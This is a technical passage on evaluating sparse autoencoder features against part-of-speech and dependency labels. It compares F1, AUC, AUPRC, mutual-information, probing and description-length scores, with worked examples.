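Correlation can use the activation values themselves instead of 0 and 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn noun has a higher activation than a randomly drawn non-noun, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a feature that carries no information about whether a token is a noun.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision over all thresholds. As the threshold falls, recall rises in steps, and AUPRC is the sum of the precision at each step times the gain in recall. For a feature that carries no information about the label, AUPRC is about equal to the label's base rate.

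The invented feature from the discussion of thresholds, scored on 200 nouns and 800 other words, can illustrate both scores. Its precision was 96% at a recall of 25%, 86% at 60% and 57% at 80%. The remaining nouns all have an activation of zero, so reaching 100% recall means accepting every word, with a precision of 20%. The area is

0.25 × 0.96 + 0.35 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0.20 ≈ 0.69

If activations within the same band count as ties, the AUC is 0.86. If there were ten times as many other words with the same distribution of activations, the AUC would still be 0.86, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.34 because there would be ten times as many false alarms at every threshold.

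SAE features produce far more ties than most classifiers do. Feature A has an activation of zero on 1,220 nouns and 8,380 other tokens, so 76% of all noun-and-other pairs are ties. Its AUC must therefore be about 0.62, the same as its balanced accuracy, however strongly it fires. Feature B fires on many tokens of both kinds, so its AUC depends much more on activation strength and could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97.

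Ties also make AUPRC sensitive to how a program draws the curve. If all of A's firings count as equally strong, a curve drawn in steps gives A an AUPRC of 0.35. A straight line from A's only real point, at 24% recall, to the end of the curve gives about 0.65, but no threshold produces the values along that line.

### Base rates and balanced test sets

Recall describes only the words that carry the label, so it does not depend on how common they are. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of other words on which the feature fires, does not depend on it either. Precision does. For base rate p, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

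precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Researchers often balance a test set so that half of the examples carry the label. Here, that would mean keeping all 1,600 nouns and drawing 1,600 of the 8,400 other tokens at random. B would still fire on 1,520 nouns, but its false alarms would fall from 2,480 to about 472. Its precision would double to 0.76 and its F1 would rise from 0.54 to about 0.85, although the feature is the same. A has few false alarms in the full set, so its F1 would stay at 0.38.

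The next table keeps the recall and false-alarm rate of each feature fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision of A | F1 of A | Precision of B | F1 of B | F1 if always firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 16% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The base rate can even reverse the ranking of A and B. With these firing rates, B has the higher F1 when the label covers more than about 9% of tokens, and A has the higher F1 when it covers less. F1 scores for NOUN and for a rare dependency relation are therefore not directly comparable, even within one treebank.

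A published precision can depend heavily on the label's base rate. In the data of Kialy and colleagues, 41% of the tokens were slang, and the slang feature's precision of 0.966 implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. If only 1% of tokens were slang, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.30. For most of their analysis, Kialy and colleagues ranked features by recall minus the false-alarm rate, which does not change with the base rate. But this difference equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. When a label is rare, most firings can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is small.

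A random sample of negative examples can also leave out the ones that activate the feature. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. When they looked at the raw counts, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. With a precision below one half, F1 cannot exceed 0.67. Section titles are so rare among tokens outside paper titles that they hardly affected the summary statistics.

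A researcher who has only a balanced sample can still estimate precision in ordinary text by putting the natural base rate into the formula, as long as the negatives are a random sample. The estimate is rough for precise features because they produce few false alarms in the sample. Feature A would have about four among 1,600 sampled tokens. If there happened to be only one, the estimated precision at a base rate of 16% would be 0.99, and if there were eight, it would be 0.90. A treebank makes the correction unnecessary because every word already has a label, so the researcher can score all of them.

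### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores to see whether each one falls when a description becomes clearly worse. Most of the scores came from earlier studies that evaluated descriptions of neurons or SAE features.

They swap "precision" and "recall" relative to the usage so far, because they treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. Their "recall" is the share of firings that carry the label, which is usually called precision for a feature detector, and their "precision" is the usual recall. They report balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC in both directions, and add "inverse" to the names of the versions defined above.

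The **missing-labels test** removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The **extra-labels test** adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. A feature that fires on exactly the nouns should score lower when only half of the nouns are labeled as nouns, and also when an equal number of random other words are labeled as nouns too.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests in eight settings on real units, none of which were SAE features. Most were neurons in image models, and two settings used the output neurons of GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. They also simulated ideal units that match a label perfectly, with the label on about 50%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of inputs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passed if this percentage exceeded 90% in all four columns. The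 names of the scores follow the definitions above, and "reversed" marks versions that treat the activation as the truth.

| Score | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | passes |
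| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | passes |
| AUPRC, reversed | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | passes |
| AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | borderline |
| Precision | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| Balanced accuracy, reversed | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 | fails |
| AUC, reversed | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | fails |
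| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | fails |
| Recall | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 | fails |
| AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 | fails |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | fails |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | fails |

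By definition, precision and recall can each stay at 1 when the labels are wrong. If a feature fires on exactly the nouns, adding the noun label to other words leaves its precision at 1, because every word it fires on still has the label. Removing the label from half of the nouns leaves its recall at 1, because the feature still fires on every word that has the label.

Most of the other failures are due to rare labels. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 10 tokens, out of 10,000, that carry a label. If 5 of them lose the label, half of the firings become false alarms and F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. But accuracy only falls to 0.9995 and balanced accuracy to 0.99975, because the feature is still correctly inactive on 9,990 tokens. If the label were on 1,600 nouns instead, removing it from half of them would lower balanced accuracy by 0.04, enough to pass. The figure of 60% occurs so often among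 the ideal units because those scores pass at the three highest label frequencies and fail at the two lowest.

Results on real units fit this explanation. In one bird dataset, where every label applied to at least 5% of the images, AUC passed both tests on 100% of the units. On GPT-2-small, AUC passed the missing-labels test for only 34% of the neurons, and accuracy passed it for 1.5%. Balanced accuracy and AUC therefore respond to wrong labels for common tags like NOUN, but they are unreliable for rare tags and most of the finer dependency relations.

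A score that passes the tests can still be unreliable in some cases. Oikarinen and colleagues show in an appendix that adding random labels raises F1 when twice the feature's false-alarm rate exceeds its F1. Feature B meets this condition, with a false-alarm rate of 0.295 and an F1 of 0.543. Adding the noun label to 1,600 random tokens would raise its F1 slightly, to 0.55, while its correlation would correctly drop from 0.49 to 0.31. Correlation is therefore the safer choice for features that fire very often.

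Cosine similarity has a different weakness, in that it scores a feature that always fires almost as high as A. For activations of 0 and 1, it is the square root of precision times recall, which gives 0.40 for the feature that always fires and 0.47 for A. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units, which does not change what the units respond to. Cosine similarity went from being one of the best scores for matching these units to their labels to being almost useless. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average first.

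They also compared the scores on units with a known function, by checking whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.88. F1 and balanced accuracy both got 0.81, although balanced accuracy had failed the missing-labels test. Recall got 0.80, AUC 0.76, accuracy 0.72, AUPRC 0.69 and precision 0.67. Reversed AUPRC got 0.84, much higher than ordinary AUPRC, so the paper's recommendation of AUPRC does not automatically apply to a feature whose activations rank words by how likely they are to be nouns. Most of these units were output neurons, and hidden features may behave differently.

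Other researchers dispute that AUPRC is better than AUC for rare labels. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUC has the same probabilistic meaning at every base rate, and that anyone interested in recall should measure it directly. According to *Resolving power* (2023), AUC and AUPRC can rank two classifiers differently when the classifiers' curves cross, and AUPRC is then higher for the one that does better among its highest-scoring examples. It also notes that an estimated precision-recall curve is imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare.

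The disagreement matters less for a claim that one feature matches one label. Such a claim is about how many of the feature's firings are correct, which AUC does not show when the label is rare. But a precision-recall curve based on 20 labelled words is too noisy to separate similar features. Reporting precision and recall at a stated threshold, along with the number of labelled words, is more informative than reporting the area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve.

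The top-and-random samples in the table show that a good score can fail on a biased sample. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails on this one, because oversampling strong activations makes it behave more like precision. They list Bricken and colleagues' work on SAEs among the studies that sampled this way. Weighting the examples to undo the oversampling would fix this.

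### Scoring features on contrasting sentences

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) use pairs of sentences instead of a treebank. The pairs cover 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, the researchers collected 50 sentences that contain it and edited each one as little as possible to remove it, for example by replacing "is eaten" with "eats". They ran both versions through Llama-3.1-8B and its SAEs, and recorded whether each feature was on or off in each sentence.

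Suppose a feature is on only in the original sentence in 20 of the 50 pairs, on in both versions in 5, and off in both in 25. The method computes two probabilities:

- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that the feature is on in the original, given that it is off in the edited version. Here it is 20 / 45, or 0.44.
- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that the feature is off in the edited version, given that it is on in the original. Here it is 20 / 25, or 0.80.

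Their harmonic mean, called feature representation confidence, is 0.57. Treating the 100 sentences as a balanced test set would give the feature a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.63.

The formula has a flaw that is easier to see in terms of counts. The score equals

2 × (on only in the original) / (2 × (on only in the original) + on in both + off in both)

so pairs in which the feature is on only in the edited sentence drop out. Suppose that in 15 of the 25 pairs where the feature was off in both versions, it now came on in the edited sentence, where the phenomenon is absent. These are all new false alarms, and they lower F1 from 0.63 to 0.53. But the method's own score rises from 0.57 to 0.73.

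The formula's threshold is also a problem. A feature counts as on when its activation is at least its median over the corpus. Many SAE features are inactive in most sentences, so their median is zero and they would count as on everywhere. The probability of necessity would then be 0, and no pairs would be left for computing the probability of sufficiency. The published averages, such as 0.82 for English syntax, must come from features with a positive median or from a rule that differs from the printed one. An appendix also describes the probability of necessity differently, as the chance that a feature remains inactive when the phenomenon is absent. In the example, that would be 45 / 50, or 0.90, instead of 0.80.

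Jing and colleagues selected the features partly for their high scores on the same pairs used for the published averages, so the averages are higher than they would be on new sentences. They also had GPT-4o inspect the ten best features for each phenomenon and reject inconsistent ones, which may have removed some features that the formula overrated.

Contrasting pairs have an advantage over treebank scores. The two sentences in a pair share their topic and nearly all their words, so a feature that responds only to the topic will be active in both and get a low score. This advantage depends on the quality of the edits. For example, one published pair changes "He was able to stabilize the situation" to "He was able to stable the situation". The edit also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a feature that fired only in grammatical sentences would look like a feature for verbal suffixes in that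 pair.

The pairs cannot show how often a feature fires wrongly in ordinary text, because half of the sentences contain the phenomenon and the other half are close copies without it. Jing and colleagues partly address this by testing three features on related constructions. Their past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the 320 sentences with the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". Even if those 320 sentences were a random sample of ordinary text, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 1%. At that rate, about half of the feature's firings would be wrong for a phenomenon that occurs in 1% of sentences.

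## Mutual information between features and labels

Precision and recall are based on counts of right and wrong firings, while mutual information measures how much knowing the feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. The same formula works for a yes-or-no label, for all 17 tags at once, and for activations of any strength.

The calculation starts from entropy, which is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the feature:

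H(label) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the label's possible values, and p is the share of tokens with each value. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. In the sample of 10,000 tokens with 1,600 nouns, the question "is this a noun?" has an entropy of −0.16 log₂ 0.16 − 0.84 log₂ 0.84 = 0.634 bits, which is below 1 because most tokens are not nouns.

The researcher then applies the same formula separately to the tokens on which the feature fires and to the rest. For features A and B, which fire on 400 and 4,000 tokens, this gives:

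| | Share of all tokens | Nouns among them | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 4% | 95% | 0.286 |
| A does not fire | 96% | 12.7% | 0.549 |
| B fires | 40% | 38% | 0.958 |
| B does not fire | 60% | 1.3% | 0.102 |

Weighting each entropy by its share of tokens gives the uncertainty that remains on average, 0.539 bits for A and 0.445 for B. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(feature; label) = H(label) − H(label | feature)

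The mutual information is 0.095 bits for A and 0.190 bits for B. When B fires, uncertainty about the label rises from 0.634 to 0.958 bits, because "noun" and "not a noun" become almost equally likely. B still has the higher mutual information because a token on which it does not fire is almost certainly not a noun.

### The choice of denominator

Mutual information in raw bits is hard to compare across labels. A perfect feature for a label on 1% of tokens scores 0.081 bits, less than A scores for nouns. *Bird's Eye* (2021), which estimates the information about whole syntactic graphs in word vectors, raises the same problem for annotation schemes with different entropies. The usual remedy is to divide the score by an entropy, but there are several to choose from.

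| Mutual information divided by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bits) | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| Entropy of the label | 0.150 | 0.299 |
| Entropy of the firing | 0.394 | 0.195 |
| Arithmetic mean of the two | 0.218 | 0.236 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.243 | 0.242 |

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) divides the mutual information by the label's entropy, which gives the share of the label's uncertainty that the feature removes. This never changes the order of features for a single label, because they all have the same denominator. Dividing by the entropy of the feature's firing instead reverses the order of A and B, because A fires rarely and its firing has an entropy of only 0.242 bits, against 0.971 for B. This version favours rare, precise features, much as precision does.

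With the geometric mean as the denominator, A and B are nearly tied. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses that denominator to group SAE features that fire on the same samples. A symmetric score suits that task because neither feature in a pair is the standard for the other. When a treebank label is the standard, the label's entropy is a more natural denominator.

Mutual information also depends on the composition of the sample. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures how well a feature's firing distinguishes two datasets and treats the two as equally likely. If nouns and other tokens were equally likely, A would score 0.12 bits and B 0.38, so B's lead would grow from twofold to threefold. As with precision, a score from a balanced sample does not apply to ordinary text.

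### Direction and strength

A feature that fires on exactly the 8,400 tokens that are not nouns has the maximum mutual information with the NOUN label, 0.634 bits, even though its F1 for NOUN is 0 and its correlation with the label is −1. This score correctly supports the claim that noun labels can be recovered from the features, because a classifier can give this feature a negative weight and identify every noun, but it is badly misleading as evidence that a single feature fires on nouns.

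Checking the direction of the association separately solves this problem. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) ranks SAE features by their mutual information with a model's behaviour, then uses those whose average activation is higher when the target behaviour occurs. For a feature's firing and a treebank tag, checking that precision exceeds the tag's base rate is enough.

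Reducing activations to firing or not firing discards any information their strength carries about the label. In the invented example of 200 nouns and 800 other words, the feature's activations fell into four bands, and the share of nouns rose from 6% in the lowest to 96% in the highest. The mutual information across all four bands is 0.302 bits. A threshold of 0, which counts every positive activation as a firing, keeps 0.223 bits and so loses about a quarter of the information. A threshold of 1 keeps 0.255 bits, and a threshold of 3 keeps 0.112 bits.

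*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this complication by assuming that how strongly a feature activates when it fires does not depend on the label. It then approximates the mutual information between the label and the feature's maximum activation over a span of T tokens, when firings are rare. This information grows in proportion to T and to the square of the difference between the feature's firing rates under the two labels. Under these assumptions, a feature scores higher on longer spans even if it is no more selective on any one token. The approximation is less accurate for very selective features, giving about 72% of the true value when the two labels are equally common and the feature fires on only one of them.

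### Chance associations in a large dictionary

Estimates of mutual information from a finite sample are too high on average. Even an unrelated feature will fire slightly more or less often on nouns than on other tokens, and every such deviation counts as information, whatever its direction. For an unrelated feature, the expected estimate is roughly

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where r is the number of activation bands, c the number of label values and N the number of tokens. For a yes-or-no firing and a yes-or-no label in 10,000 tokens, this is 0.00007 bits, which is negligible. Ten activation bands and all 17 tags raise it to 0.01 bits.

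The expected estimate understates the effect of chance when a researcher picks the best of many features. If a label occurs on 20 of the 10,000 tokens and each of 100,000 features fires on 15 random tokens, about 40 features will fire on at least two of the labeled tokens by chance. Each of these features scores about 0.001 bits or more, which is over ten times the expected estimate and nearly 5% of the label's entropy. Subtracting the expected estimate barely lowers these scores.

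Dividing by the entropy of the firing makes the problem worse. A feature that fires only once in the sample, on a noun, then scores 0.18, almost as much as B, although a single random firing has a 16% chance of landing on a noun.

Adding up mutual information scores across the dictionary also adds up their estimation errors. *Key Path Identification* describes an earlier selection rule that keeps the highest-ranked features until their mutual information reaches a chosen share of the total for the whole SAE. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 130,000 unrelated features would add about 9 bits to that total, although a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information. Even with perfect estimates, the total would count the same information more than once when features duplicate each other.

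A shuffled-label test accounts for the search over many features. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels to tokens, recomputes every feature's score and records the highest. After a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima gives a threshold that the best feature in an unrelated dictionary would exceed only one time in twenty. A simpler safeguard is to select the feature on one set of sentences and score it on another.

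Shuffling individual tokens tests only whether some association exists. A feature that fires only on the word "the" will easily pass this test for DET, because shuffling breaks the link between "the" and its tag.

Sorting activations into bands is enough to estimate mutual information for one feature, but a whole activation vector has too many possible values for this to work. *MIST* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate mutual information and tests the network on finding 2 informative features among 32. Those features are normally distributed, whereas an SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so the result may not transfer to SAEs.

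### Information beyond the tag or the word

Many dependency relations are nearly predictable from the part of speech. A determiner usually has the relation det, a coordinating conjunction cc and a punctuation mark punct. A feature for the tag therefore scores well on the relation too. Conditional mutual information removes this overlap by measuring how much the feature reduces the uncertainty that remains when the tag is already given:

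I(feature; relation | tag) = H(relation | tag) − H(relation | tag, feature)

The researcher computes mutual information separately for the words with each tag, then averages the results, weighting each by how common its tag is.

This invented example uses a determiner feature in a sample of 10,000 tokens. The sample has 800 words tagged DET. Of these, 780 have the relation det, and no other words have that relation.

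| Words | Total | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| DET with relation det | 780 | 704 |
| DET with another relation | 20 | 16 |
| All other tags | 9,200 | 80 |

For the relation det, the feature has a precision of 88%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.89. It carries 0.289 of the relation's 0.395 bits of entropy, or 73%. The tag leaves only 0.0135 bits of uncertainty about the relation, all of it among the 800 determiners. The feature fires on 90% of the determiners that have the relation and 80% of those that don't, which reduces the remaining uncertainty by only 0.0001 bits, about what chance would produce in a sample of this size.

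By contrast, a feature might fire only on nouns, and more often on subjects than on other nouns. If 300 of the 1,600 nouns are subjects, and the feature fires on 210 of them and on 130 other nouns, 38% of its firings are wrong. Yet it carries 0.032 bits of information beyond the tag, about 240 times as much as the determiner feature. F1 alone would make the determiner feature look like better evidence of syntax.

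A word's part-of-speech tag does not fully determine its dependency relation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports an entropy of 3.61 bits for tags and 4.48 bits for relations in English treebank data. Knowing the tag can reduce uncertainty about the relation by at most the tag's entropy, so at least about 0.9 bits remain on average. This figure is rough because the two entropies come from slightly different samples.

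The same method can condition on the word itself. This is useful for SAE features because a feature tied to a few word forms can share a lot of information with a tag but add nothing about the tag beyond what the word already provides. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in one GPT-2 layer can activate on a single token without context. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the features that rank highest for reasoning text have more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

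Subtracting the word's score from the feature's score does not measure how much the feature adds to the word. Suppose that half of 100 tokens are word forms that are usually nouns, and the other half are forms that are usually verbs. In each half, 10% of the tokens have the less usual tag, and a feature fires on exactly these 10 exceptions. Since 5 of them are nouns and 5 are verbs, the feature alone carries 0 bits about the tag. The word's usual tag carries 0.531 bits, so subtraction gives −0.531. But the two together determine every tag, so the feature adds the remaining 0.469 bits.

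In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this reasoning to compare layers. They train one classifier on a word's context-free embedding and another on that embedding together with the layer under study, then take the difference between their results. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits about tags for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent loss was therefore information that the word already supplied. For relations, the first layer adds about 1 bit to what the word supplies, roughly five times as much as for tags.

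Conditioning on the word form splits the data into many small groups. A form that occurs once contributes nothing, since a single token leaves no uncertainty to remove. Forms that occur a few times inflate the estimate, because each adds its own upward bias. With 1,000 ambiguous forms in 10,000 tokens, the total bias would be about 0.07 bits, close to A's whole score for nouns. A safer test uses a few frequent forms that occur with two tags, such as "have" as AUX and VERB.

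### Why an encoder cannot add information

Pimentel and colleagues use mutual information to question probing as a whole. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much a representation reveals about a label should estimate the mutual information between the two. A probe's average loss cannot fall below the true uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known, so the label's entropy minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better classifier gives a tighter bound. This conflicts with the common advice to keep probes simple so that they cannot learn the task by themselves.

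The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a variable can increase its information about something else. A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. They also contain no less if every word in every sentence gets a different vector, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. This condition is mild, since two vectors of hundreds of real numbers are very unlikely to coincide. The vectors therefore contain as much information about the label as the sentence does, however well or badly the model organises it, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language rather than about the model.

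Their own experiments on English show how much of that information needs no context:

| Bits of uncertainty left | Tags | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any input | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Given the word's identity | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Given a pretrained context-free embedding (fastText) | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Given multilingual BERT's vector | 0.23 | 0.45 |

For relations, the probe receives both the word and its head. For tags, BERT's vectors gave no better estimate than fastText's in six of the eleven languages tested, and often a slightly worse one. In theory BERT's vectors cannot do worse, since they also determine the word. They did worse in practice because real probes learn from limited data and fall short of the bound.

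The same argument applies to SAEs. An SAE computes its code from the activation vector, so the code cannot contain more information about a tag than the vector does, and the vector of a left-to-right model cannot contain more than the text up to that point. The code may contain just as much as the vector, even though the SAE's reconstruction loses something. With 192 active features out of 131,072, there are about 2²⁰⁸⁰ possible firing patterns, and 2¹⁸ would be enough to give every token in GUM a different one. The full code of an SAE with random, untrained directions would contain the same amount of information about a tag as a trained SAE's, as long as different vectors still got different codes.

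However, the theorem only sets an upper bound on the information in individual features. Feature A has 0.095 bits about nouns, another feature may have none, and how the total is divided among features depends on the dictionary. The critique therefore undermines total information as evidence for an SAE, but not the claims about single features and small groups. Bondielli and colleagues make a similar distinction when they cite the critique and ask how the information is organised across features.

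### Information for a limited classifier

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object to the assumption of unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is of any use to an ordinary reader. They replace the remaining uncertainty in the formula with the lowest average loss that any predictor in a chosen family V can achieve:

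I_V(input → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label | input)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every function. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so a model's layers can make a tag easier to predict without adding to the total information about it.

For SAEs, the choice of V determines which of the three claims of agreement is tested. Single-feature rules test the one-feature claim, classifiers limited to k features test the group claim, and linear classifiers on the whole code test recoverability.

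Recent work compares a restricted score with an unrestricted one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a study of image models, adjusts the F1 of the best single feature for how well a linear classifier can detect the class. *AdaptiveK* (2025) divides the accuracy of a classifier on the top K features by the accuracy on the full SAE code. A ratio of accuracies overstates how informative weak features are. On a balanced yes-or-no task where the full code reaches 95%, a useless feature still gets 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.53, while a ratio of mutual information would be 0.

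Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, answer the original critique differently, by limiting the data. They measure the information a learner gains after a given number of labelled examples. This can be negative, because a learner with few examples may overfit and predict worse with the input than without it. They found that BERT's long vectors worsened predictions in this way when data were very scarce. A code with 131,072 entries is prone to the same problem unless the learner favours solutions that use few features.

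### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also measures how hard the labels are to learn from the activations. A sender who has the labels must transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations, and the total includes the bits needed for the classifier they both use. In the online version, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same classifier on that block, use it to compress the next one, and then retrain on everything sent so far. The total code is short if a few examples are enough to learn the rule.

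Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are to be encoded, and the first 100 take 1 bit each. With one feature that matches nouns, a classifier might learn the rule from those 100 labels and need only 0.05 bits for each of the remaining 900, for a total of 145 bits. With a separate feature for each noun form, the classifier would keep encountering nouns that weren't in its training data. If it averaged 0.5 bits for each of the remaining 900 labels, the total would be 550 bits, even if both classifiers eventually became perfect.

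Voita and Titov tested the method by comparing real tags with tags assigned at random to each word form. On ELMo's context-free layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%). But the random tags took 267 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 163, because the probe had to memorise the random assignments. The ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length stayed the same.

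*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online version of description length to look for properties of speech sounds in models of word formation. Work on sparse dictionaries tends to use description length for another purpose. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), for example, counts the bits needed to transmit the activations themselves at a fixed level of error. A dictionary can score well on this measure with features that match no label.

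### Selecting a few informative dimensions

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use treebanks in 36 languages to ask how many dimensions of a word's vector a probe needs to predict attributes such as tense, number and case. Their method adds one dimension at a time, always the one that most improves prediction on held-out words. Training a new classifier for every candidate would take tens of thousands of runs per attribute, so they fit one multivariate Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each attribute value. They can then get a probe for any subset of dimensions, without retraining, by dropping the other dimensions from the Gaussians' parameters.

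About 35 of multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions were enough on average, with little gain from adding more, and fastText needed about 10. Accuracy would have been misleading here as well. For Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, but guessing the most common value did too, and the normalised mutual information was close to zero.

Adding dimensions one at a time can find combinations that a ranking of individual scores misses. In the earlier toy dictionary of 100 words, P fires on all the nouns and some adjectives, and Q fires on adjectives and verbs. P alone provides 0.446 bits about NOUN, and Q alone provides 0.094. Once P is included, however, Q adds 0.275 bits, bringing the total to the label's full 0.722 bits. In contrast, a second copy of feature A has a score of 0.095 bits by itself but adds nothing once the first copy is included.

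The Gaussian probe is a poor fit for SAE features. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their estimates began to fall after a certain number of dimensions, although true mutual information never falls when a variable is added. They attribute this to the vectors not being Gaussian, and they report the best score of any subset as a lower bound. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. One version of its probe beat the Gaussian one on half of the random subsets of 10 dimensions and on 99% of those with 250. SAE activations are much less Gaussian than those vectors, with a large spike at zero and a one-sided tail. Counting firing patterns avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution, but ten features already have 1,024 possible patterns, too many to estimate for a rare label, so a classifier has to replace the counts.

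## Scoring a whole dictionary against a whole set of labels

Scoring every feature of the Llama-3-8B SAE against all 17 tags produces 2.2 million scores, and the 37 dependency relations would add 4.8 million more. To measure how well the whole dictionary agrees with the treebank, a researcher has to select some of these scores and average them. Different selection rules can give very different results for the same dictionary.

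### Three matching rules

These are invented F1 scores for four features and three tags:

| | NOUN | PROPN | VERB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Feature 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Feature 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Feature 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

**Best feature for each label** takes the highest score in each column. Feature 1 scores highest for both NOUN and PROPN, feature 3 scores highest for VERB, and the average of the three scores is 0.48. This rule tests whether the dictionary contains a detector for each tag, but it allows one broad feature to count as the detector for several tags.

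**Best label for each feature** averages the highest score in each row, which gives 0.43. It tests whether the features in general respond to grammatical categories. An SAE trained on ordinary text will score low even if it has a perfect detector for every tag, because most of its features are unrelated to grammar.

**One-to-one assignment** uses each feature and each label at most once, so it tests whether the tags have separate detectors. The best assignment gives NOUN to feature 2, PROPN to feature 1 and VERB to feature 3, and averages 0.45. A greedy program that starts with the highest score in the table would give NOUN to feature 1. That leaves feature 2 for PROPN, with a score of only 0.10, and lowers the average to 0.37. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists it among existing ways to compare SAEs trained from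 different random seeds.

Papers use different names for these rules. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls its rule "one-to-one", but that rule lets one feature match several labels, so it is the best-feature rule.

### Perfect precision by chance

Suppose that each of 131,072 features fired on five tokens picked at random from a text in which 16% of the tokens are nouns. The chance that all five are nouns is 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 9,500, so about 14 features would fire only on nouns. Each would have perfect precision for NOUN, and anyone who looked up its activating examples would find five nouns.

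These features have low recall, which keeps their F1 low. In a sample with 1,600 nouns, five correct firings give an F1 of 0.006. But F1 is less effective at filtering out chance matches when the label is rare. In the earlier example of a label on 20 of 10,000 tokens, about 40 of 100,000 random features fire on at least two labeled tokens. Each of them has an F1 of at least 0.11, while a feature that always fires gets 0.004.

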